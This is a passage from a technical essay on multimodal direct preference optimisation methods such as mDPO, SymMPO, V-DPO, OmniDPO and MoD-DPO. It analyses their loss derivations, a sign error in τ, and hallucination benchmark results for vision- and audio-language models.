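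The experiment does not show that a model ignores images after DPO, because a model that learns nothing new from images at this stage may keep the visual ability it already had. DPO with images also raised the score by only 0.17, which weakens the comparison, since two treatments that both do little will look alike. *V-DPO* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a less extreme result. It measured the log-probability of accurate answers minus that of hallucinated ones, before and after preference tuning. This difference grew by 18.5 nats when the model had the image and by 7.6 when it had only the question. About two-fifths of the improvement therefore needed no image, but the rest did.

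### The same answer under two images

The remedy in mDPO is a second kind of preference pair, in which the answer stays fixed and the image varies. Let $m'$ be a degraded copy of the image. The new loss asks the model to find the chosen answer more probable with the true image than with the copy, relative to the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m',q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m',q)}\right)$$

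If training raises the answer's log-probability by the same amount under both images, the two increases cancel and this loss stays the same. A stronger language prior therefore can't reduce it.

Wang and colleagues also noticed that DPO often makes the chosen answer less probable, which it can do without penalty as long as the rejected answer loses even more. They added an anchor that pushes up the reward of the chosen answer itself:

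$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)} - \delta\right)$$

They set $\delta$ to zero and trained on the unweighted sum of the DPO loss and these two losses. The degraded copy was a random crop of the image. Their wording doesn't make clear whether the crop removed up to a fifth of the image or kept only that much, but they say the copy contains "insufficient visual information", which fits the second reading better.

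| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHalBench score | Hallucination rate, MMHalBench | Descriptions with invented objects, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image pair | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

On MMHalBench, the anchor alone adds 0.08 and the image pair alone adds 0.22, but together they add 0.68. One plausible reason is that the image pair, like DPO, constrains only a difference, so the model can satisfy it by making a good answer less probable under both images, as long as the probability falls further under the degraded one. The anchor discourages this.

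About half of the total gain came from questions that contain a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. This is the improvement one would expect if the model had begun to check the question against the image, but the category has only 12 questions. On questions about objects' attributes, mDPO scored 3.08, below the untuned model's 3.92. Hallucination may also have fallen partly because the model said less. On AMBER, another benchmark, Bunny's descriptions covered 75.6% of the objects present before tuning and 67.4% after mDPO. But for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a larger open model from 2023, coverage rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%, while the rate of hallucinated responses fell from 34.7% to 24.5%.

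### The constant that does not cancel

This image-pair loss became a standard form, and *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still starts from it. The loss compares two different inputs, so the normalising constant $Z$ no longer cancels. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that a method without two answers to the same input has to learn the constant explicitly.

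Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, worked out what happens when a method simply leaves it out. Let $u$ be the margin in the image-pair loss, and let

$$c = \beta\log Z(m,q) - \beta\log Z(m',q).$$

The derivation calls for the loss $-\log\sigma(u+c)$, whereas mDPO and its relatives use $-\log\sigma(u)$. Since $c$ does not depend on the parameters in training, the gradients of the two losses are

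$$-\sigma\big(-(u+c)\big)\,\nabla_\theta u \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u.$$

Omitting the constant doesn't change the direction of each pair's gradient, only how much the pair counts. Liu and colleagues argue that this still harms the model, because the weight of a pair can't adapt to how informative the images are. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, also treat the missing constant as a bias that shifts the decision boundary by an arbitrary amount for each training example.

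Neither paper measures $c$, but its definition sets some limits. $Z(m,q)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's answers, so $\beta\log Z$ always lies between the lowest and highest rewards for that input. The same algebra applies when the soundtrack varies instead of the image. In the dog example, suppose the correct answer has a reward of 0.38 and the wrong one a reward of 0, both for the silent clip and for its copy with real barking. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference probabilities used earlier, $c$ is −0.09, and the weight on the pair at the start of training should be 0.52 instead of 0.50. With any other reference probabilities, the weight would still be between 0.41 and 0.59. With long free-text answers, the rewards may differ far more, and the distortion could be serious.

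The constant also vanishes under another reading. Preferences between answers to one input fix the rewards only up to an amount that may vary with the input, and one can choose this amount so that $Z = 1$ everywhere. The image-pair loss is then exact if preferences between images follow the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards normalised in this way. Only the results of training support that assumption, because no labeller compared two images for the same answer in mDPO's data. The loss is therefore better criticised for relying on an arbitrary assumption than for a mistake in algebra.

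### Two images and two answers

Liu and colleagues avoid the assumption by giving the second image a correct answer of its own. Their method is SymMPO, short for symmetric multimodal preference optimisation. For each image $m$ it finds the most similar image $m'$ in the dataset and obtains a good answer to the same question for each, $y$ and $y'$. Each answer then serves as the rejected answer for the other image. With $\ell(m) = \log\pi(y\mid m,q) - \log\pi(y'\mid m,q)$, the loss is

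$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell_\theta(m) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta[\ell_\theta(m') - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(m')]\big).$$

Each half is an ordinary DPO loss with a single input, so its constants cancel exactly.

The design's second advantage, which may matter more, is that a shift that ignores the images can't reduce this loss from its starting point. Suppose training strengthens only the language prior, raising $\ell_\theta$ by 3.8 for both images. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first half of the loss improves, but the second half gets worse by more, and the total rises from 1.386 to 1.422. Kaushik and colleagues' revised premises worked the same way.

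SymMPO keeps the DPO loss and the anchor and adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two preference gaps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}} = \big([\ell_\theta(m)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)] + [\ell_\theta(m')-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(m')]\big)^2$$

The bracket adds the shifts for the two images, so a shift shared by both doubles, while equal and opposite shifts cancel. Liu and colleagues present this term as a way to keep the two gaps equal, but it also penalises drift in the language prior.

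They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image–prompt pairs and with the same settings.

| Benchmark | Untuned | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench, score out of six | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| AMBER, accuracy | 71.8% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 41.7% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 44.3% |
| Object HalBench, responses with hallucination (lower is better) | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |

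SymMPO beat mDPO on every measure, often narrowly, and did so again on a model with 13 billion parameters. It's much less clear that the cancelled constant caused the improvement, because SymMPO also trains on a second correct answer for each question and has the margin penalty. When Liu and colleagues removed the pair loss, the MMHalBench score fell from 2.89 to 2.53. Removing the margin penalty lowered it more, to 2.40, and removing the anchor lowered it to 2.39. On Object HalBench, the model hallucinated slightly less often without the pair loss (18.1%) than with it (19.5%).

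The effect of the margin penalty is suspiciously large. Its weight in the total loss is 0.0001, so a difference of ten nats between the gaps adds only 0.01. If removing such a small term can lower the score by half a point on a benchmark of 96 questions, chance may account for much of the variation between these figures, including SymMPO's lead of 0.18 over mDPO. A direct test would keep mDPO's data and add an estimate of $c$ to its margin, but neither Liu et al. nor Deng et al. report one.

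Deng and colleagues make the constants cancel in a different way. They show the model both images at once and add an instruction to answer from the first or the second, so the chosen and rejected answers share exactly the same input. Users normally show a model only one image, so the method needs a further term to transfer what the model learned from two images to the one-image case. Deng and colleagues report the best overall performance on five benchmarks. However, they made their second images by careful local editing, and those images also improved several rival methods, so some of the progress comes from better data rather than from the loss.

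The older results support the same conclusion. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with LLaVA-1.5-7B, 49.0% of responses on Object HalBench contained invented objects after DPO and 35.7% after mDPO. In the later comparison, the rate after DPO was 12.9%, and mDPO did worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the automatic captions behind their preference pairs, which tend to miss fine detail. This explanation is incomplete, because the DPO model learned from the same captions. The drop from 49.0% to 12.9% with DPO is much larger than any difference between the losses.

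Such differences may come from whether the training answers are on-policy, meaning that the reference model could plausibly have written them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the outcome depends largely on this. Wang and colleagues' answers came from a collection written by 12 models, whereas Liu and colleagues had another model rewrite answers that the reference model had produced. The two datasets also differ in size and in how their makers identified errors, so this comparison is only suggestive.

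### Rewarding distance from the text-only answer

V-DPO changes the objective from which DPO starts. Xie and colleagues keep the reward and the KL penalty, and add a reward for giving different answers with and without the image:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(m,q,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid m,q)\big) + \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

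The last term is a counterfactual KL term whose swapped input has no image at all. In practice the model receives zeros in place of the image. If one holds the text-only distribution fixed, the solution satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid m,q) \;\propto\; \left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,\exp(r/\beta)}{\pi(y\mid q)^{\alpha/\beta}}\right]^{1/\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The denominator reduces the weight of answers that the question alone makes likely. The exponent $1/\gamma$ is greater than one, so it also sharpens the whole distribution. $\alpha$ must stay below $\beta$, because otherwise the best policy would put all its probability on one answer.

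In the silent-dog example, the whole recording takes the place of the image. Ordinary DPO left a probability of 5.0% on the wrong answer, "yes". With $\beta = 0.1$ and an invented $\alpha$ of 0.02, this falls to 1.4% if the question alone suggests "yes" with a probability of 0.9. If the question alone suggests "no" just as strongly, it falls only to 4.1%. V-DPO therefore favours a correct answer less when the language prior agrees with it. A prior that is usually right contains useful information, but V-DPO treats it the same way as a misleading one.

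Xie and colleagues' implementation weakens the link between this objective and training by applying a stop-gradient to the guidance factor, which compares the model's probabilities with and without the image. Training then treats the factor as a constant and can't change it directly. Without a further normalising step, the factor would change only the weight of each pair's DPO gradient, not its direction, much as the missing constant does. Pairs in which the image already favours the chosen answer would get more weight.

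V-DPO improved only slightly on DPO. Xie and colleagues edited photographs to show unlikely things, such as a couple cutting a pile of rocks instead of a cake, and built 5,000 preference pairs from the results. Training on these pairs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's question-level accuracy on HallusionBench from 13.2% to 22.0% with DPO and to 22.2% with V-DPO, so nearly all of the improvement came from the edited images. With 5,000 human-labelled pairs, accuracy rose to 16.7% with DPO and 17.4% with V-DPO. Many of the edited-image pairs also kept one answer and varied the image, so they involve the same unmatched constants as mDPO.

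### What a pair specifies and a divergence does not

A KL term compares two whole distributions without specifying which way the probabilities should move, so a sensitivity term can reward a model whose answers are all reversed. If such a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the silent dog and 0.10 for real barking, the divergence is 1.99 nats, the same as for the correctly trained model.

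An input pair distinguishes the correct model from the reversed one. If the chosen answer is "no" and the second input contains barking, the pair loss is 0.69 before training. It falls to 0.60 for the correct model and rises to 0.86 for the reversed one.

Each pair involves only one written answer. Under a degraded image, a model can make that exact sentence less probable and a paraphrase of it more probable, which lowers the loss while hardly changing the meaning of the model's output. A KL term over complete answers would also count the paraphrase as a change, since neither term measures meaning. Neither term needs a correct answer for the swapped input, but SymMPO does. When the second image was entirely black, so that no meaningful second answer existed, SymMPO lost its usual advantage and mDPO did better.

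The most important difference is that the pair loss cannot train invariance. It always falls as the margin grows, so minimizing it can only push the model to respond more differently to the two inputs. An invariance term is minimized when the divergence is zero, which the model can reach.

### Noise in every picture and soundtrack

The lack of an invariance term matters most when a model takes several kinds of input. *OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends input pairs to models that take video, sound and text. It adds random noise to the video in one copy of each clip and to the soundtrack in another. It also adds a video loss and an audio loss to the DPO loss, each with the form of mDPO's image-pair loss and a weight of one. The video loss trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher probability with clear video than with noisy video, and the audio loss does the same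 for the soundtrack.

For the ordinary DPO loss, Chen and colleagues needed answers that differed in their use of sound. One model described the soundtrack in words. A second model, which could see the video but not hear it, wrote the chosen answer with this description and the rejected answer without it. The dataset has 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos.

Both noise losses apply to every pair, whichever sense the question is about. For the silent dog, the audio loss is sensible, because the model should give "no barking" a lower probability when the soundtrack is unclear. But the video loss trains the model to give that same answer a higher probability when the dog is clearly visible, while the invariance test requires the probability to stay the same.

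Chen and colleagues' own ablation suggests that this does harm. They tried each loss separately on Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, and counted how often the model correctly said that something was absent.

| Training | Questions involving sound and text | Questions involving picture, sound and text |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 78.0% | 90.5% |
| Audio loss only | 82.5% | 93.5% |
| Video loss only | 63.0% | 66.0% |
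| Full method | 83.5% | 94.5% |

The video loss alone made the model much more likely to say that absent things were present. Chen and colleagues describe this as interference between the senses and recommend using both losses, which removed the harm on these questions. But the two losses may just balance each other on average. The combined objective does not specifically train the model to use the soundtrack for questions about barking and the picture for questions about dogs.

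None of the objectives in mDPO, SymMPO, V-DPO or OmniDPO penalises a change in the answer when an irrelevant input changes. mDPO's random crop can remove a part of the picture irrelevant to the question, and the loss will still reward the model for becoming less sure. SymMPO's margin penalty compares preferences for two different correct answers, so it does not test invariance either. Deng and colleagues come closest by making the model answer from one image with another in view, but they never replace the second image to check that the answer stays the same.

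*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports what can happen when training corrects reliance in only one direction. Its test gives a model an image and a text that conflict. Before tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text far more often when the two came in one order and the image far more often in the other, by about 68 percentage points each way. DPO on 1,834 preference pairs slightly reduced the model's reliance on the image in the second order but increased its reliance on the text in the first.

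## Invariance and sensitivity terms inside direct preference optimisation

MoD-DPO adds the invariance term missing from OmniDPO and the other objectives above, and combines it with a sensitivity term. The question determines which input each term applies to. In one training example from Chaubey and colleagues, the video shows an embroidery machine stitching a logo onto a cap, and the soundtrack contains the whirring of a machine. The question is whether the sewing machine is visible. The chosen answer is "yes", with a short description of the picture, and the rejected answer is "no", with the explanation that a machine can only be heard. The video is relevant and the soundtrack is irrelevant, although a model that ignored the video could reasonably guess "yes" from the whirring.

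### The objective for a question about video

Let $a$ be the audio, $v$ the video and $x$ the question, and let $a'$ and $v'$ be swapped copies of the two recordings. The objective involves four output distributions:

$$p(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid a,v,x), \qquad p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid a,v,x),$$

$$q_{\mathrm{inv}}(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid a',v,x), \qquad q_{\mathrm{sens}}(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid a,v',x).$$

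The first is the trained model's output on the original clip and the second is the reference model's. The other two come from the trained model again, with only the audio swapped for $q_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and only the video swapped for $q_{\mathrm{sens}}$. For a question about the video, MoD-DPO starts from

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta_{\mathrm{inv}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\mathrm{inv}}) + \beta_{\mathrm{sens}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\mathrm{sens}}).$$

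The reward and the first penalty are the same as in ordinary preference tuning. The last two terms are for invariance, which uses swapped audio, and sensitivity, which uses swapped video. Chaubey and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, $\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}$ to 0.02 and $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$ to 0.05.

Both counterfactual KL terms compare the model with itself, so a parameter update changes both sides of the comparison. Chaubey and colleagues therefore apply a stop-gradient to $q_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $q_{\mathrm{sens}}$ within each training step. Without some such restriction on $q_{\mathrm{sens}}$, the objective would have no maximum, because the model could increase the divergence without limit by making its usual answer ever less probable on the swapped video.

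### Solving for the best policy

With the swapped-input outputs fixed, $p$ is the only unknown. Each KL term contains a sum of $p(y)\log p(y)$, multiplied by that term's own weight. Collecting these sums gives

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,s(y) - \tau\sum_y p(y)\log p(y), \qquad \tau = \beta+\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}},$$

where $s(y)$ gathers everything that does not depend on $p$:

$$s(y) = r(y) + \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta}\; q_{\mathrm{inv}}(y)^{\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}}}{q_{\mathrm{sens}}(y)^{\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}}}.$$

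The probabilities must sum to one. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles this by adding $\lambda\big(\sum_y p(y)-1\big)$ to $J$ and setting the derivative with respect to each $p(y)$ to zero:

$$s(y) - \tau\log p(y) - \tau + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are the same for every answer, they affect only the normalisation, and the solution is

$$p^*(y) \;\propto\; \left[\frac{e^{r(y)}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta}\; q_{\mathrm{inv}}(y)^{\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}}}{q_{\mathrm{sens}}(y)^{\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}}}\right]^{1/\tau}.$$

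An answer gains probability if the model would still give it with different audio and loses probability if the model would still give it with the wrong video. At the reported weights, $\tau$ is 0.07. Multiplying each power by $1/\tau$ gives $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $q_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $q_{\mathrm{sens}}$ exponents of 1.43, 0.29 and −0.71.

In the silent dog example, now with the soundtrack as the relevant input, the earlier probabilities of "yes" were 0.70 on the original clip, 0.20 with the picture swapped and 0.75 with real barking. With these and the same reward gap of 0.38, the formula gives "yes" a probability of 0.45%, compared with 5.0% under ordinary DPO's best policy. Most of the difference arises because a $\tau$ of 0.07 lets the model move further from the reference than a $\beta$ of 0.1 does. Even if neither swap had changed the output, the formula would give 1.0%.

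### The implied reward and the loss

From here the derivation follows DPO. Taking the logarithm of the solution and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \tau\log p(y) - \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta}\; q_{\mathrm{inv}}(y)^{\beta_{\mathrm{inv}}}}{q_{\mathrm{sens}}(y)^{\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}}} + W.$$

$W$ comes from the normalisation and does not depend on the answer, so it cancels as $Z(x)$ did in DPO. Write $\ell$, $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\ell_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{sens}}$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers under the four distributions. The loss is then

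$$\mathcal{L}^{v} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(M)\big], \qquad M = \tau\,\ell - \beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}} - \beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\,\ell_{\mathrm{inv}} + \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\,\ell_{\mathrm{sens}}.$$

The cancellation is exact, unlike in mDPO's image pairs, because both rewards belong to the original clip and the swapped copies enter that clip's objective only as fixed distributions.

For a question about sound, the two recordings exchange roles. The invariance log-ratio then comes from the clip with swapped video, and the sensitivity log-ratio from the clip with swapped audio:

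$$\mathcal{L}^{a} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\,\ell - \beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}} - \beta_{\mathrm{inv}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid a,v',x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid a,v',x)} + \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid a',v,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid a',v,x)}\right)\right]$$

The complete loss is $\mathcal{L}^{v}+\mathcal{L}^{a}$, so the same swapped video tests sensitivity on one question and invariance on another.

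Some questions need both recordings, such as whether a sound fits the picture. For these Chaubey and colleagues offer an optional version that drops the invariance term, since no input is irrelevant, and swaps both recordings at once:

$$M^{av} = \tau\,\ell - \beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid a',v',x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid a',v',x)}$$

Their supplement keeps the symbol $\tau$ here without redefining it. Without an invariance term, the same derivation gives $\beta-\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$, or 0.05 at the reported weights. Like any test that changes two things together, this version can't detect when a model relies on only one of them, because a model that uses the sound and ignores the picture will also change its answer. Replacing a barking dog with a meowing cat leaves the correct answer at "yes", so the sensitivity term would reward a mistake, whereas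 noise in both recordings removes the evidence altogether. Adding such questions to the training data did not significantly improve the results.

### The sign of τ

The first version of the paper, from 3 March 2026, prints $\tau$ in the main text with a plus sign in front of $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$. The second version, from 27 March, changes this to a minus sign after the loss but keeps the plus sign after the formula for the best policy. The derivation in the supplement supports the minus sign, since the sensitivity term enters the objective with the opposite sign to the two penalties.

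A simple case confirms it. Suppose that every answer has the same reward and that neither swap changes the reference model's output. Changing the model then gains nothing, so the best policy should be $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With the minus sign, the three exponents add up to one and the formula returns $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With the plus sign, $\tau$ is 0.17 and the exponents add up to 0.41, so the formula would lower a 70% probability of "yes" to 59%.

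The sign also determines whether the solution is a maximum. Setting a derivative to zero finds a stationary point, which could equally be a minimum. The second derivative of $J$ settles the matter:

$$\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial p(y)^2} = -\frac{\tau}{p(y)}$$

The mixed derivatives are zero. If $\tau$ is positive, $J$ curves downwards in every direction, so the stationary point is the maximum. If $\tau$ is negative, $J$ curves upwards, so the formula gives the worst policy, and the maximum puts all the probability on a single answer. If $\tau = 0$, the objective is linear in $p$, and the maximum again puts all the probability on a single answer, unless several tie for best.

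With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{inv}} = 0.02$, $\tau$ reaches zero at $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}} = 0.12$. The loss multiplies the log-ratio that training adjusts by $\tau$, so the gradient vanishes at 0.12, and above it training would make the rejected answers more probable than the chosen ones. A developer who went by the plus sign would not see this limit. For questions that need both recordings, the limit is 0.10.

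Released code would show which sign the experiments used. In March 2026, the method's project page, *Towards Mitigating Cross-modal Hallucinations in Omni LLMs using Modality Decoupled Preference Optimization*, did not link to any code. In May, Chaubey's GitHub account, ac-alpha, listed the paper but had no repository for it among its pinned projects.

When tuning $\beta_{\mathrm{sens}}$, Chaubey and colleagues found that accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no" began to drop sharply above 0.1. With a minus sign, we would expect trouble at about this value, while with a plus sign nothing special happens to the loss there. This is only weak evidence for the minus sign, because too strong a sensitivity term could do harm with either sign.

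If the code had used the plus sign, training would still have moved in the right direction, since 0.17 is positive, but it would have weighted the pairs differently. For example, if a pair has a log-ratio of 5 under the reference model and the swaps make no difference, the margin at the start of training should be zero, as in DPO, but the plus sign would make it 0.5. The loss would give too little weight to pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

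### What the stop-gradient leaves of the two terms

Substituting the definition of $\tau$ into the margin makes the parts easier to read:

$$M = \beta(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta_{\mathrm{inv}}(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{inv}}) - \beta_{\mathrm{sens}}(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{sens}})$$

The first part is DPO's margin. The second measures how much the original audio helps the chosen answer, and the third how much the original video helps it. Because of the stop-gradient, training treats $\ell_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{sens}}$ as numbers, and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ comes from a frozen model anyway. Only $\ell$ responds to the parameters, so the gradient for one pair is

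$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\,\tau\,\sigma(-M)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell.$$

DPO's gradient has the same direction, $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$. The swapped inputs affect only the weight $\sigma(-M)$, which sets how much the pair counts. The factor $\tau$ also replaces $\beta$, but it is the same for every pair, so a different learning rate could offset it. The gradient has no term that directly makes the outputs on the original and audio-swapped clips more similar, or the outputs on the original and video-swapped clips more different.

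Suppose, with invented figures, that the trained model's log-ratio for the sewing-machine pair is 10 and the reference model's is 5. With the audio swapped it drops to 2, so the whirring was doing much of the work. With the video swapped it is still 8. The margin is

$$0.07\times 10 - 0.1\times 5 - 0.02\times 2 + 0.05\times 8 = 0.56,$$

and the weight is $\sigma(-0.56)$, or 0.36. The table compares this model with two others that prefer the chosen answer just as strongly but make more use of the video.

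| What the answer depends on | Original | Reference | Audio swapped | Video swapped | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the audio | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Audio and video | 10 | 5 | 2 | −8 | −0.24 | 0.56 |
| The video alone | 10 | 5 | 10 | −8 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

DPO would give all three a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38. MoD-DPO gives the least weight to the model that would have been right without seeing the machine, and the most to the one that already answers from the video alone. It therefore trains a model less on a correct answer that the model would give without the evidence.

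This happens because the sensitivity term rewards any difference from the model's output on the swapped video, regardless of direction. If that output favours the correct answer, moving away from it makes the model less sure of the correct answer, which conflicts with training on the label. The two objectives agree when the output favours the wrong answer, since moving away from it then makes the correct answer more likely.

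The same reasoning applies to the invariance term. When the irrelevant input supports the correct answer, as the whirring does, the term raises the margin and lowers the weight. When the irrelevant input is misleading, the term lowers the margin and raises the weight. For the silent dog at the start of training, the visible dog supports the wrong answer and the margin is −0.06, which raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.51. The change is tiny because one-word answers have small log-ratios. Answers in MoD-DPO's training data are a sentence or longer, so their log-ratios can be much larger.

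The stop-gradient also prevents training from increasing the margin in this loss by lowering $\ell_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and raising $\ell_{\mathrm{sens}}$. That would make the model less sure of the correct answer when the audio changed and more sure of it when the video was missing, the opposite of what both tests require. The loss was derived for fixed distributions and makes sense only while they stay fixed. Methods that train such terms with a direct gradient, as in reinforcement learning on images, have to add the divergences themselves to the loss.

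### Whether reweighting can teach a model where to look

The best argument for MoD-DPO is that, as a pair's log-ratio $\ell$ grows, the pair's weight falls faster if the model is learning from the wrong input than if it is learning from the right one. Suppose an update raises $\ell$ by one nat because the model has learned something from the video, which is the right input here. The log-ratio also rises on the audio-swapped clip, where the video is intact, but not on the video-swapped clip, so the margin grows by 0.05. If the model has instead learned from the audio, the log-ratio rises on the video-swapped clip but not on the audio-swapped one, and the margin grows by 0.12. Under DPO the margin would grow by 0.10 in both cases. The weight falls as the margin rises, so under MoD-DPO it falls more slowly than under DPO in the first case and faster in the second.

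This requires the model to meet the same pair, or similar pairs, repeatedly. Chaubey and colleagues train MoD-DPO for one pass through the data (a single epoch), so each of the 18,112 preference pairs contributes at most one update. For any given pair, the two swapped recordings only make that update larger or smaller. What the model learned from earlier pairs can still affect the weight of later ones, and reweighting the pairs changes the average direction of training across the dataset.

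The objection is that the extra weight often goes to the wrong pairs. If the model gets a pair wrong because it ignores the video, its log-ratio might be −5 on the original clip, on both swapped clips and under the reference model. The margin is then zero and the weight is 0.50, which is lower than the 0.60 for the pair in the bottom row of the table, which the model already answers correctly from the video. When the model ignores the video, swapping the clip makes no difference to the log-ratio, so the sensitivity term has nothing to act on. The term can therefore favour pairs on which the model already uses the video, but it cannot identify the pairs on which the model needs to start using it.

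For those pairs the method relies on the preference labels, as DPO does. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the rejected answers from information about the other recording, so a rejected answer about sound typically describes something seen. In one example the question is whether a chair is making a sound, and the rejected answer claims that a dog "can be seen barking on the noisy chair". Training on such pairs penalises cross-modal mistakes even under plain DPO.

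The derivation also suggests that the two terms would do more than reweight if several people labelled each pair. If they preferred the chosen answer 73% of the time, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 1 and training would settle there. For the sewing-machine pair, that margin corresponds to a log-ratio of 16 if the model still gives the answer without the video, and 28 if it doesn't. The swapped inputs would then determine the model's final confidence. With one fixed label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training has no such endpoint.

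### The language-prior penalty

In the two single-modality losses, every swapped copy leaves one recording intact, so neither term isolates what the model would say from the question alone. An extended version of the method, MoD-DPO++, adds a penalty for answers that the text alone makes probable. *AVERE* (Chaubey, Pang, Siniukov and Soleymani, 2026), an earlier paper on recognising emotions in video, also penalises reliance on text.

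Let $\pi_{\mathrm{txt}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability of an answer from a frozen model that receives only the question, and let $\gamma$, which Chaubey and colleagues set to 0.05, be the weight of the penalty. The equation for the final loss adds the penalty outside the sigmoid, where it would change the reported loss but not the updates, because the frozen model's probabilities don't depend on the parameters being trained and so have zero gradient. The preceding equation, for the reward, places the penalty inside the sigmoid, where it shifts the margin and therefore the pair's weight in the gradient.

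The experiments probably used the second form, because results with and without the penalty differ, and the first form could produce such differences only by chance. If the text-only model had been trainable, the penalty would have had a gradient outside the sigmoid, but this would also have required additional backward passes, and the paper's count of the computation includes none.

The penalty's effect inside the sigmoid depends on its sign, which depends on whether the penalty enters before or after the derivation. Let $\ell_{\mathrm{txt}}$ be the text-only log-ratio. If we add the penalty $-\gamma\log\pi_{\mathrm{txt}}(y\mid x)$ to the reward in the objective, solving for the reward as before moves the penalty to the other side of the equation and adds $\gamma\,\ell_{\mathrm{txt}}$ to the margin. If we instead subtract $\gamma\log\pi_{\mathrm{txt}}(y\mid x)$ from the implied reward after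 the derivation, the margin changes by $-\gamma\,\ell_{\mathrm{txt}}$.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when it has only the text of the question about barking. For the silent dog, where "no" is correct, $\ell_{\mathrm{txt}}$ is −2.2. The plus sign lowers the margin by 0.11 and raises the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.53, which discounts the language prior. The minus sign lowers the weight to 0.47, so the pair would count for less because the text is misleading.

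With that sign, the penalty resembles a sensitivity term whose swapped input has neither audio nor video. Its advantage is that it is an average of log-probabilities rather than a KL divergence, so it contains no $p\log p$ and leaves $\tau$ unchanged. A KL term like V-DPO's, with a weight of 0.05, would have reduced $\tau$ from 0.07 to 0.02, close to the point where the objective no longer has a sensible maximum.

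### The cost of the extra passes

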